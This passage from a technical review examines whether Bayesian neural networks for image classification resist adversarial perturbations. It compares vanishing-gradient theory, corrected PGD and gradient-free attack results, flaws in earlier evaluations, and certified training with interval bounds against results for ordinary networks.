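The proof of the extension therefore assumes a much narrower geometry, a linear subspace, which natural images don't form. If the data lay on a circle, the inside would not mirror the outside, and the slopes might not cancel. Bortolussi and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that the slopes cancel approximately on curved manifolds, because for many kernels only nearby training points influence a prediction, and a smooth manifold is nearly flat at close range.

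In the flat case, it is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from averaging, because an ordinary network trained to the optimum with a squared weight penalty is protected too. The part of each first-layer weight vector that points off M has no effect on the training data, so the penalty shrinks it to zero (in the toy case, w₂ becomes 0). This single network's output then stays the same however far an input is moved off M, which is a stronger guarantee than the theorem gives for the average. Bortolussi and colleagues list no such penalty in the training settings for their ordinary networks.

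### Gradients in finite networks

Bortolussi and colleagues checked the theory on a known manifold. They trained networks on inputs with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, placing all the data on the line x₁ = x₂, and measured the average slope of the prediction perpendicular to the line. For HMC, they varied the amount of noise the model assumes in the training targets.

| Hidden neurons | HMC, assumed noise 0.4 | HMC, assumed noise 0.1 | Ordinary network |
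|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.054 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.048 | 0.123 |

The HMC slopes are much smaller, as predicted, and mostly shrink with width. But by the mirror argument, the exact posterior would give a slope of zero at every width, so the HMC slopes probably reflect sampling error more than the distance from the infinite limit. The slopes of the ordinary networks also shrink with width.

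Carbone and colleagues trained BNNs on two image datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), using either HMC or VI. The HMC network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 1.8 million parameters. They computed the mean loss gradient for 1,000 test images per dataset while increasing the number of posterior samples. With one sample, the gradients were far from zero. With 100 samples, nearly all components were close to zero. The components approached zero faster for HMC than for VI as samples were added.

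Averaging should shrink the gradient somewhat whenever the members differ. The mean of N independent gradients centred on zero shrinks like 1/√N but doesn't reach zero. If the toy case is extended to 100 blank pixels whose weights follow a standard Gaussian, an FGSM attack with ε = 0.1 shifts the score of one network by about 8 and the averaged score of 100 stored networks by about 0.8. The smaller shift can still be enough to change a prediction. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient with a meaningful sign can still guide an effective attack.

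### Attacks, ensembles and accuracy

They therefore attacked the networks directly, on 500 images per dataset at ε = 0.1, using 250 posterior samples to compute each gradient. As a control, they also moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

| Network | Random | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
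| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues reasonably conclude that the gradients are uninformative. But the same numbers are weak evidence of robustness, because the lowest figure in each row sets only an upper limit on robust accuracy. The HMC network's robust accuracy on MNIST is at most 85%, and we can learn little about how much lower it is from an attack that does less damage than random changes.

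The conference version of the paper also compares BNNs with deep ensembles on 1,000 MNIST images. PGD reduced the accuracy of one ordinary network from 97.7% to 1.45%, and that of a BNN trained with VI from 96.1% to 89.8%. Averaging alone did not protect an ensemble of 100 networks, whose accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.3%.

This result also fits poorly with the cancellation theory. In the toy case, 100 random starts would give w₂ random signs, so an ensemble would get nearly the same cancellation as a BNN. Since the real ensemble gained nothing, its members probably shared most of their sensitive directions. VI's advantage is also hard to attribute to a better approximation of the posterior, because Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles were closer to HMC than mean-field VI was, though they used CIFAR-10 and different networks.

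Bortolussi and colleagues repeated the attacks on networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, using 50 posterior samples. They added the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, another gradient method, and set ε to 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST. The attack columns show the share of test images on which the attack failed.

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
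| MNIST, VI | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

HMC did better than VI, and VI did better than ordinary training, which fits the theory. The sizes of the gaps are less consistent. On MNIST, VI withstood PGD on 93.8% of images in one paper and 50.8% in the other, at the same ε but with different networks. HMC also lost seven percentage points of clean accuracy on MNIST, and the later table has no random control.

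Both papers also compare accuracy with robustness across more than 1,000 BNNs with different settings. They measure how far an FGSM attack moves the softmax output, averaged over test images. Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. Among HMC networks the trend was reversed, and wider networks were also more robust. VI networks behaved more like ordinary ones, with a weaker trade-off in the later paper. The reversal for HMC would be expected if better-fitting, wider networks come closer to the theorem's conditions, but it would also appear if FGSM became worse at finding damaging perturbations in those networks. Because ε differed between training methods, only the trends are comparable.

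Attacks that don't use the network's gradient could separate these explanations. Bortolussi and colleagues tried one, ZOO, which estimates the gradient from many queries to the model, and found BNNs much more resistant to it than ordinary networks. But ZOO still follows a gradient, so it should fail wherever the true gradient is uninformative. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti, 2020) used a genetic algorithm that needs no gradient at all. It starts from random points in the ε-ball, keeps those with the highest loss, then recombines and mutates them. Against HMC networks on MNIST, ZOO did about as well as PGD, while the genetic attack was up to 40% more effective. Those networks still did considerably better than ordinary ones usually do, but PGD had made their advantage look larger than it was.

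*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) accepts the vanishing-gradient theory but attributes the robustness reported for trained BNNs to coding errors in the experiments.

### Why the theorem is not a certificate

The theorem covers only the slope at the centre of the ε-ball. Suppose one pixel changes by δ and two members have the margins

0.4 + 3δ − 60δ²  and  0.4 − 3δ − 60δ²

At δ = 0 their slopes are +3 and −3, which cancel. The average margin is 0.4 − 60δ², and at δ = 0.1 it is −0.2, so the prediction flips. An attack that starts at δ = 0 never moves because the gradient there is zero, but one that starts at δ = 0.01, where the slope is −1.2, follows the slope to the failure. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out success even for gradient attacks with random starts, because they compute gradients off the manifold.

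A bound on curvature would close the gap. If the average margin at x is m, its slope there is zero, and its second derivative in every direction stays below C in size throughout the ball, then the prediction is safe for every perturbation of Euclidean length below

√(2m / C)

In the example, C is 120 and the safe distance is about 0.082. Neither paper derives such a bound for a BNN. The slope would also have to vanish for the predictor in use, which averages a finite number of networks from an approximate posterior. Carbone and colleagues say that there is no rigorous way to test how close a trained BNN is to the limit, and that their result gives no guarantee about the safety of BNNs trained on finite data.

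Standard proof methods can't use the cancellation either. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that only the mean slope vanishes. The members' slopes still vary, so each member can remain vulnerable. In the example, the per-member certificate of Wicker and colleagues would prove safety only up to about 0.060, even with exact bounds. With IBP and LBP, it certified nothing for their PGD-resistant HMC network.

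## Attacks on Bayesian networks trained in practice

Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on what any proof method could certify for the same model. For BNNs trained in the standard way, careful attacks bring this bound close to zero at the perturbation sizes researchers usually test. Much of the earlier evidence that BNNs are robust came from attacks that were too weak, often because they handled posterior averaging incorrectly.

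### Which gradient the attacker needs

Let pᵢ be the probability that member i gives to the correct class, and p̄ the mean over the N members. The standard loss for the averaged prediction is −log p̄, so the attacker should follow

∇(−log p̄) = −( Σᵢ ∇pᵢ ) / ( Σᵢ pᵢ )

Many implementations compute a loss gradient for each member and average those instead:

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇(−log pᵢ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ ( ∇pᵢ / pᵢ )

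Dividing by each pᵢ separately gives the most weight to members that are already wrong. Suppose there are two classes and three members, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first lowers one member's pᵢ to 0.0001 and leaves the other two at 0.9. The second lowers all three to 0.4. The mean of the three losses is 3.14 for the first perturbation and 0.92 for the second, so an attack on the mean loss picks the first, but p̄ is then 0.6 and the prediction stays correct. The loss of the average is 0.51 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so an attack on that loss picks the second, which lowers p̄ to 0.4 and flips the prediction.

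Feng and colleagues therefore recommend attacking the loss of the average. However, Däubener and Fischer (2022) point out in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* that the two gradients are equal when the loss is linear in the network's output, for example when it is the margin against a fixed rival class.

Even with the right formula, the attacker still has the smaller problem of estimating a ratio of two averages from a limited number of samples. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) note that inserting sample means into such a ratio gives a biased gradient. They construct an unbiased estimate by combining estimates from different sample sizes.

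### Accuracy under attack

Feng and colleagues trained BNNs with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field VI, and function-space VI, a newer form of VI that works with the functions a network computes instead of its individual weights. They used a four-layer convolutional network and ResNet-18, a larger standard image classifier. The attacker knew the whole model and ran 40 steps of PGD with 10 fresh posterior samples at each step. The BNN predicted with 100 samples. The table gives the accuracy of the convolutional networks under attack.

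| Network | MNIST, ε = 0.3, FGSM | MNIST, ε = 0.3, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1, FGSM | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4% | 0.6% | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| Dropout | 10.2% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 5.4% |
| Mean-field VI | 2.6% | 0.6% | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| Function-space VI | 41.9% | 0.6% | 23.9% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary | 37.2% | 1.1% | 34.7% | 8.0% |

All five networks had clean accuracy above 99% on MNIST and above 92% on Fashion-MNIST. Under PGD, their accuracy fell below the 10% expected from random guessing, and the ordinary network was slightly more accurate than all the BNNs. No proof method could certify more than 0.6% of the MNIST test images for these BNNs at ε = 0.3.

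On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the ordinary ResNet-18 kept 4.7% accuracy under PGD. Dropout kept 4.2%, mean-field VI 5.3% and function-space VI 5.2%. The VI networks' lead of about half a point is too small to matter in practice, and Feng and colleagues found no significant difference overall. All three BNNs did beat the ordinary network under FGSM, a one-step attack, with accuracies of 26.5% to 43.9% against 24.0%, so testing with FGSM alone would have made them look more robust.

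These perturbations are large enough to defeat almost any network without special training, so one model can't do much better than another. Feng and colleagues also tested the smaller values of ε that certificates usually cover, while varying the random seed, prior variance, learning rate and length of training. Accuracy under attack depended strongly on these choices, and they saw no marked advantage for BNNs. They compared ranges of results, so they could have missed a small advantage, but probably not a large one.

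Their HMC networks had only about 100,000 parameters, and the sampling runs were short. According to the appendix, they discarded 100 samples, kept 100, and used 10,000 training images. The appendix gives an accuracy of about 96% for this setup, but the main results list 99.3% for HMC on MNIST, so the appendix may describe a different run. The results are therefore evidence against HMC as people can run it on small networks, but weaker evidence about the exact posterior. Feng and colleagues also cite a 2021 doctoral thesis by Arno Blaas, who compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness.

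*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a more recent comparison, relies on FGSM. It reports that a BNN had the advantage on MNIST at small ε but lost accuracy sharply as ε grew. On CIFAR-10, a non-Bayesian method that predicts sets of classes resisted larger perturbations better than the BNN, an ensemble and an ordinary network. Because Feng and colleagues' results differ between FGSM and PGD, the BNN's advantage at small ε is weak evidence of robustness.

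### Errors in earlier evaluations

Feng and colleagues also examined the published code behind several positive results and found that every implementation they checked applied softmax twice. Standard attack software takes raw scores and applies softmax before computing the loss, but a BNN outputs probabilities that have already gone through softmax. If the BNN is completely certain of one class out of ten, a second softmax reduces that class's probability from 1 to 0.23. The attack then uses a much flatter version of the prediction.

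The code of Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues applied softmax twice and averaged the members' gradients. The networks' scores before softmax were also so large that numerical overflow set many of the gradients to exactly zero, which gave PGD no direction in which to change the image. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while searching for perturbations, removed the second softmax, attacked the loss of the average, and tested the resulting images on the unscaled network. PGD accuracy on MNIST was 2.2% for HMC and 0.1% for VI, compared with the 97.0% and 93.8% that Carbone and colleagues had reported.

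This comparison exaggerates the effect of the errors, because Feng and colleagues give ε = 0.3 for the corrected attack, while the original figures were for ε = 0.1. The comparison on Fashion-MNIST is fairer because both groups used ε = 0.1. Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% for HMC under PGD, and Feng and colleagues measured 6.7% on their own HMC network. The architectures differ, but that alone can hardly explain such a large gap.

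The double softmax and the averaged gradients also appear in the code for Wicker and colleagues' 2021 study. Feng and colleagues estimate that a correct attack would lower the reported accuracy of the study's HMC network on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1 from 40% to around 6%. On MNIST, an HMC network in the same study withstood PGD, but IBP and LBP certified no test images. Loose bounds may explain part of that gap, but given the flaws in the attack, the network may also have been much less robust than PGD suggested.

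In 2021, Jiaru Zhang and colleagues also claimed to make BNNs more robust by adding a training penalty. They tested this with an attack that took its gradient from a single sampled network and used a step size tens of thousands of times larger than ε, so every step jumped to a corner of the ε-ball. After Feng and colleagues corrected the attack, the BNN's accuracy under PGD on MNIST at ε = 0.16 fell from 11.4% to 4.2%.

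Some simple checks would have exposed several of these problems. Feng and colleagues advise researchers to check for vanishing gradients during the attack and to increase ε until the model fails. If it never fails, the attack is probably flawed. They also suggest attacking an ordinary network whose weights come from the posterior. If the attack easily fools that network but seems unable to fool the average, it may be mishandling the averaging.

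### How many networks each side samples

When a BNN draws new networks for every prediction, the attacker computes a perturbation on one set of networks and the defender classifies the result with another. Däubener and Fischer analyse what follows from this mismatch. For a linear classifier, they prove that an attack δ fails exactly when, for every rival class,

m / ( ‖g‖ · cos α ) > ‖δ‖

Here m is the margin over that rival and g is the margin's gradient, both for the networks that make the prediction. All lengths are Euclidean. The angle between δ and the direction in which the margin falls fastest is α. If α is 90° or more, the attack fails however long δ is.

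The attacker can reduce α by drawing more networks. Suppose the true mean gradient has length 1 and each sampled network adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. A gradient from one network then points about 70° away from the true mean. With 10 networks the angle is about 41°, and with 100 it is about 16°. Against a BNN that predicts with the exact average, an attack based on one network would need to be about three times as long as an ideal one. In Däubener and Fischer's experiments, every model's accuracy under attack fell when the attacker used more samples. Attacks with many steps need fewer samples per step because they draw new networks at each step.

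The number of networks the defender draws matters much less. Averaging more of them makes g less noisy, which reduces α but also shortens g. The product ‖g‖ · cos α is the component of g along the attack, and its expected value is the same for any number of samples. Däubener and Fischer tested this with a single-step attack that used 100 samples. For a BNN trained with VI on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack was 35.8% with one prediction network and 36.5% with 100, while clean accuracy rose from 83.0% to 85.2%. Accuracy under attack stayed at about 47% for a dropout network on CIFAR-10. The largest change was a gain of about three points in a related type of random network.

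These results are weak evidence that averaging adds almost no robustness, because the attacker targeted the average of 100 networks rather than the one network that made the prediction. A direct attack would have been a harder test for the single network.

Robustness that comes from the attacker and the operator using different samples also cannot contribute to a certificate. Däubener and Fischer's condition applies to one given perturbation, but a certificate must cover every perturbation in the ε-ball, including the one that an attacker with the operator's samples would find. If the operator stores a fixed set of networks and the attacker knows them, the attacker can use the same samples.

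### Transferred attacks

*Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the largest advantages for BNNs. They trained an ordinary network and several BNNs of the same design on German traffic signs and on satellite images that may contain aircraft. They generated every adversarial image against the ordinary network, then tested the BNNs on the same images. On the traffic signs at ε = 0.1, PGD reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 2.4%, while the BNNs remained 73% to 79% accurate.

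The attack images were designed to fool the ordinary network and then transferred to the BNNs. A second ordinary network trained from a different random start would have been the obvious control, because it too would probably have resisted some of these images. Pang and colleagues' results suggest that randomness in the weights contributed little to the BNNs' resistance, because BNNs with random weights only in the final classifier did almost as well as those with random weights in every layer.

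FGSM, the weaker attack on the ordinary network, transferred better than PGD. It reduced the BNNs' accuracy on the traffic signs to between 53% and 60%, so their robust accuracy cannot be higher than that. On the satellite images, transferred PGD examples reduced the BNNs' accuracy to between 21% and 28%. A direct attack might have lowered these accuracies further, and Feng and colleagues' attack broke networks trained with one of the same VI methods.

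*Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), a paper on adversarially trained BNNs, reports a less favourable measurement of transfer. Between an ordinary network and a BNN, both without adversarial training, transferred attacks in either direction lowered accuracy by about 85% as much as direct attacks did, so the two models evidently share most of their weaknesses.

### Adversarially trained BNNs

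Liu and colleagues found that a BNN on its own was no more robust than an ordinary network. Their method, Adv-BNN, therefore combines VI with adversarial training, which trains a model on PGD examples instead of the original images. Under attack at ε = 0.035, Adv-BNN reached 45.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 31.1% for an ordinary adversarially trained network. On STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, the accuracies were 37.6% and 27.4%, respectively.

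The original evaluation of Adv-BNN used a PGD attack that drew one new network at each step, on the expectation that the noise would cancel over many steps. Even 1,000 steps barely changed the result. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) instead averaged the gradients of several networks within each step. On STL-10, this lowered Adv-BNN's accuracy from 37.6% to 30.3% at ε = 0.035 and from 21.1% to 8.6% at ε = 0.07. Extra steps probably had not helped because each step has a fixed size, so a noisy gradient keeps moving a pixel around inside the ε-ball instead of letting it settle at the edge, where it would do the most damage.

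Zimmermann also retuned the ordinary network's training and trained another Adv-BNN on the stronger attack. The table shows accuracy on STL-10 under attacks that use averaged gradients for the two BNNs and standard PGD for the ordinary network.

| Adversarially trained network | Clean | ε = 0.035 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
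| Adv-BNN, trained on the stronger attack | 53.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The last network beats its ordinary counterpart at both values of ε, by 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points. Zimmermann cautions that the choice of training settings could explain such small differences. At ε = 0.035, the original Adv-BNN is as accurate as the ordinary network under attack and six points more accurate on clean images. But Zimmermann averaged the gradients of the members' losses, which is still weaker than attacking the loss of their average prediction, so the BNNs' true robustness may be lower. The comment covers only STL-10 because problems in the published code prevented tests on the other datasets.

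Feng and colleagues add that Adv-BNN's distribution over weights doesn't approximate the posterior for the original data, because the training images keep changing. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, address this problem by including a random attacker in the probabilistic model and averaging the likelihood over the images this attacker might produce. Bayes' rule then gives a proper posterior for the modified model. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case with a single fixed attack and a single weight setting.

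### Detecting attacks by their uncertainty

A BNN that misclassifies adversarial images could still be useful if it were uncertain about them. Feng and colleagues tested this on image sets that were half clean and half adversarial. They had the system reject the most uncertain images first, and averaged its accuracy on the rest over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that always rejected the clean images first 12.5%.

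In a second test, the other half of the images came from a different dataset, such as clothing for a network trained on digits. The system should reject these images, but the attacker perturbed them to make the network more certain about them. The attack on adversarial detection, called PGD+, first changes the predicted class and then lowers the uncertainty.

| Method | Adversarial images, MNIST | Adversarial images, Fashion-MNIST | Foreign images, MNIST | Foreign images, Fashion-MNIST |
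|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60.2% | 41.3% | 47.2% | 45.1% |
| Dropout | 27.3% | 28.9% | 20.0% | 21.4% |
| Mean-field VI | 20.3% | 24.9% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Function-space VI | 17.5% | 24.2% | 15.5% | 15.2% |

Without an attack, all four methods scored about 84% on foreign images for MNIST. Under attack, most did much worse than random rejection, because they were more certain about the manipulated images than about the genuine ones. Plain PGD, which targets only the predicted class, was enough to fool most of the detectors. HMC did best, and on adversarial MNIST images it remained somewhat better than random, although Feng and colleagues count this as a failure too. They did not include ordinary networks in these tests, so the results don't show whether a BNN detects attacks better than a single network's confidence would.

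They also corrected Smith and Gal's 2018 experiment on photographs of cats and dogs, which had suggested that disagreement between dropout samples reveals adversarial images. The code had left a normalisation layer in training mode, so statistics from each group of test images could influence the predictions and help tell the groups apart. It had also clipped the noisy comparison images to between 0 and 1, although their pixel values ranged up to 255, which destroyed most of their content. After the corrections, detection was no better than chance. Rejecting uncertain inputs with a guarantee requires other methods, such as those based on randomized smoothing.

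### The choice of prior

Most of these studies used Gaussian priors. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) compared a Gaussian prior with three heavier-tailed ones, which pull most weights close to zero but let a few remain large. One was the horseshoe, an established prior of this kind. The other two also divide a limited amount of variance among the weights entering each neuron.

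One experiment used HMC to train networks with 16 hidden neurons on a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 features, then attacked 100 posterior samples separately with FGSM. In the table, "safe" means the attack changed no sampled network's prediction, and "unsafe" means it changed every sampled network's prediction.

| Prior | Safe | Partly safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 58.3% | 27.0% | 14.7% |
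| Horseshoe | 58.3% | 39.5% | 2.2% |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 62.7% | 34.0% | 3.3% |
| Dirichlet Student's t | 76.1% | 21.1% | 2.9% |

The Gaussian prior had by far the most unsafe outcomes, and only the Dirichlet Student's t prior had a much larger share of safe ones. A plausible explanation is that the heavier-tailed priors remove the influence of irrelevant features. A perturbation bounded by ε can change all 30 features at once, so a network that relies on fewer of them gives the attacker fewer ways to change its output. If so, each sampled network has this benefit even without averaging, and a certificate that bounds each network separately could use it.

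This evidence is limited to a small table of measurements and a one-step attack that may have missed many failures. Attacking each sampled network separately also measures probabilistic robustness, so the results do not show how often the averaged prediction would change. A prior's scale can matter as well as its shape. Feng and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Blaas and Roberts, who varied the scale for a small fully connected network trained with variational inference. Narrow priors limited how fast the network's output could change with its input and made it more robust, but also prevented it from fitting the data.

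## Training Bayesian networks for certified accuracy

BNNs trained in the standard way have almost no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation sizes, so even a better proof method could not certify much unless the training changes. In 2021, Wicker and colleagues built robustness into the likelihood, which lowers the posterior weight of networks that small perturbations can fool. They trained the same types of BNN with three objectives, which separates the effect of the objective from that of the posterior approximation. They did not train an ordinary network for comparison, but published results for such networks provide part of that comparison.

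### The robust likelihood

For a training image x with label y, the standard likelihood of a weight setting w is p_clean, the probability that the network with these weights gives to y. Let p_worst be the lowest probability it gives to y anywhere in the ball of radius η around x. The robust likelihood is the weighted sum

p(y | x, w) = λ · p_clean + (1 − λ) · p_worst

Wicker and colleagues used λ = 0.25, so the worst case counts three times as much as the clean image. With λ = 1, the formula reduces to the standard likelihood.

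Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the clean image and 0.30 in the worst case, while another gives it 0.90 and 0.80. The standard likelihood is slightly higher for the first network, but the robust likelihood is about 1.8 times as high for the second (0.83 against 0.46). Likelihoods multiply across training images, so 100 images like this one would shift the posterior odds towards the second network by a factor of about 10²⁵.

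The robust likelihood's values for all possible labels generally add up to less than one, although Wicker and colleagues describe it as a well-defined probability. The shortfall arises because each label has its own worst perturbation. For example, if the probability of one of two classes ranges from 0.6 to 0.8 within the ball, the worst cases for the two labels are 0.6 and 0.2, which sum to 0.8. The formula still works as a loss, since multiplying it by the prior and rescaling gives a proper distribution over weights. This distribution is a generalised posterior, which uses a chosen loss instead of a model of how the labels arose. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) explicitly takes this view, defining a robust posterior as the minimiser of an objective built on an adversarial loss. It also studies how well that posterior generalises with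 and without an attacker.

### Replacing the worst case with a bound

Computing p_worst exactly takes too long for use in training, so Wicker and colleagues replace it with p_IBP, the same IBP lower bound that their certificate uses. Training therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the true robust likelihood. A loss of zero would prove that every training image is safe. Raising the probability at the point that PGD finds gives no such guarantee, because PGD can miss worse points.

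Using a bound also changes which networks gain posterior probability. Two networks with the same true worst case get different likelihoods if IBP bounds one of them more tightly. The posterior therefore favours weights that are easy to verify as well as weights that are robust. This helps certification, but it makes the posterior depend on the proof method as well as the data.

Each step of VI draws one weight setting from the current Gaussian. It computes p_clean with an ordinary pass through the network and p_IBP with an interval pass. The loss is

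−log( λ · p_clean + (1 − λ) · p_IBP )

plus a penalty for moving the Gaussian away from the prior. The IBP bound is differentiable, so gradient descent can update the mean and spread of each weight. Wicker and colleagues used this loss with three VI methods: Bayes by Backprop, which follows the plain gradient, and NoisyAdam and VOGN, which follow a rescaled version called the natural gradient. They also used it with SWAG. In HMC, the loss becomes part of the potential energy, which shapes the landscape that the simulated particle moves over.

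All these methods evaluate the loss on one network at a time, so they reward each member for being certifiable alone, not for having different weaknesses from the other members. This training objective suits the certificate for the averaged prediction well, because that certificate also bounds each member separately. But neither the objective nor the certificate can use cancellation between members.

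### Three objectives compared

Wicker and colleagues trained each type of BNN with three likelihoods: the standard one, a robust one that used PGD to estimate the worst case, and a robust one that used IBP to bound it. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the networks had a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, and both η and the test perturbation ε were 0.1.

With the standard likelihood, all five MNIST posteriors had similar clean accuracy and a certified accuracy of exactly 0%. The HMC posterior withstood PGD better than the others, but the attack had the flaws that Feng and colleagues later identified. Training with PGD raised accuracy under attack to around 80% for every method, but certified accuracy stayed at 0%. IBP training gave similar accuracy under attack, and the SWAG network reached a certified accuracy of about 75%, the highest of the five. Because certified accuracy is a lower bound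 on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, this network's robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 lies between about 75% and roughly 80%.

The choice of posterior approximation therefore made no difference to certified accuracy on MNIST until the objective changed. Even with IBP training, HMC did not beat SWAG, which describes only the region around one solution. This is weak evidence about the exact posterior because the HMC chain was short and probably stayed close to its starting point. With the robust likelihood, the chain started from a network that gradient descent had already trained for 10 epochs, discarded 3 iterations and kept 25 samples.

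On CIFAR-10, Wicker and colleagues used a small convolutional network and a much smaller perturbation of 1/255. They tested only SWAG, NoisyAdam and VOGN, because not all five methods train reasonably accurate BNNs on this dataset. Standard and PGD training again gave certified accuracies close to zero. With IBP training, certified accuracy reached about 50%, again with SWAG, at a clean accuracy of around 60%.

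A network trained to have tight IBP bounds will do well when tested with IBP. Wicker and colleagues therefore also computed every certificate with LBP, which is tighter and played no part in training. LBP also certified no MNIST images for the BNNs trained in the standard way or with PGD, so the looseness of IBP alone doesn't explain their certified accuracy of zero. But LBP is also loose, and an exhaustive verifier might have certified some images.

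The results for Fashion-MNIST only partly fit this pattern. IBP training gave a certified accuracy of up to 73% at ε = 0.1, but PGD training also raised certified accuracy considerably when the bounds were computed with LBP. Some PGD-trained BNNs were therefore provably robust even though IBP could not verify it. Wicker and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that PGD found stronger adversarial examples to train on because the less accurate Fashion-MNIST networks were easier to attack.

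They also searched for each image's certified radius, the largest ε at which they could certify it, using linear bounds instead of IBP. IBP training roughly doubled the average certified radius compared with standard training, while PGD training did not increase it significantly. This doubling is compatible with the rise in certified accuracy from 0% to 75%, because an image whose certified radius grows from 0.06 to 0.12 changes from uncertified to certified at ε = 0.1. The BNNs trained in the standard way had certificates, but only for smaller perturbations.

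IBP training also made the BNNs less confident on images from a different dataset, such as clothing for a network trained on digits. The standard BNNs trained on CIFAR-10 were more confident about photographs of house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images, and IBP training reversed this for every method except SWAG. However, Wicker and colleagues define uncertainty as the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, which leaves out disagreement between the networks. An ordinary network trained with IBP might become less confident in the same way.

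### Sensitivity to the training settings

Certified accuracy depended strongly on λ for the three VI methods. Lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.25 raised the certified accuracy of Bayes by Backprop on MNIST by about 50 percentage points. The shape of the loss may explain this. If a network assigns probability 1 to the correct class on the clean image but p_IBP is zero, the loss is −log λ. This is only 0.29 for λ = 0.75, compared with 1.39 for λ = 0.25, so training with the larger λ can leave many images uncertified without raising the loss much.

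Training with a radius η below the test perturbation led to worse certificates, and values far above it also hurt the VI methods. Wicker and colleagues followed Gowal and colleagues in raising η gradually during training, to a final value 10% above the perturbation they wanted to certify.

They also drew the perturbation size from an exponential or Rayleigh distribution with a scale of 0.1. This raised accuracy under PGD by about four to five percentage points when they trained with PGD, but lowered certified accuracy when they trained with IBP. With the exponential distribution, 63% of draws are below 0.1, and robustness to these smaller perturbations is not enough to certify robustness at 0.1. With both distributions, about 14% of draws are above 0.2, where IBP bounds are much looser. They estimated the average over perturbation sizes from only 10 draws per batch, which may have added noise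 to training.

### Ordinary networks trained with IBP

Certified training of ordinary networks is older than the Bayesian version, and its results on MNIST are much better. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 97.8% at ε = 0.1 with an exact solver and 97.1% with IBP bounds alone, so the choice of proof method accounts for almost none of the 22-point gap to the best BNN. Even their smallest network, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 100 neurons, certified about 75% of MNIST images with IBP at ε = 0.4 (the median of ten training runs), which matches the best BNN's certified accuracy at ε = 0.1.

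Newer methods also use IBP, but combine it with adversarial training. In Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, the method is called AD-CERT. It first trains a teacher network on PGD examples, then trains a student of the same architecture with the loss

(1 − α) · D + α · L_IBP

Here D measures how far the student's prediction on an adversarial image is from the teacher's prediction on the clean image. L_IBP is the loss at the worst logits that IBP allows, and α sets the balance between the two. The sum is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness. After training, a verifier checks each test image by combining linear bounds with an exhaustive search.

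The table compares certified accuracies. The retuned IBP row comes from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that reimplemented the main certified training methods, and is given here as Melis and colleagues report it.

| Network | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BNN with SWAG (Wicker and colleagues) | about 75% | about 50% at 1/255 |
| Ordinary, small (Gowal and colleagues) | – | 43.6% at 2/255 |
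| Ordinary, large (Gowal and colleagues) | 97.8% | 50.0% at 2/255 |
| Ordinary, retuned IBP | 98.3% | 56.0% at 2/255 |
| Ordinary, AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 98.5% | 65.1% at 2/255 |

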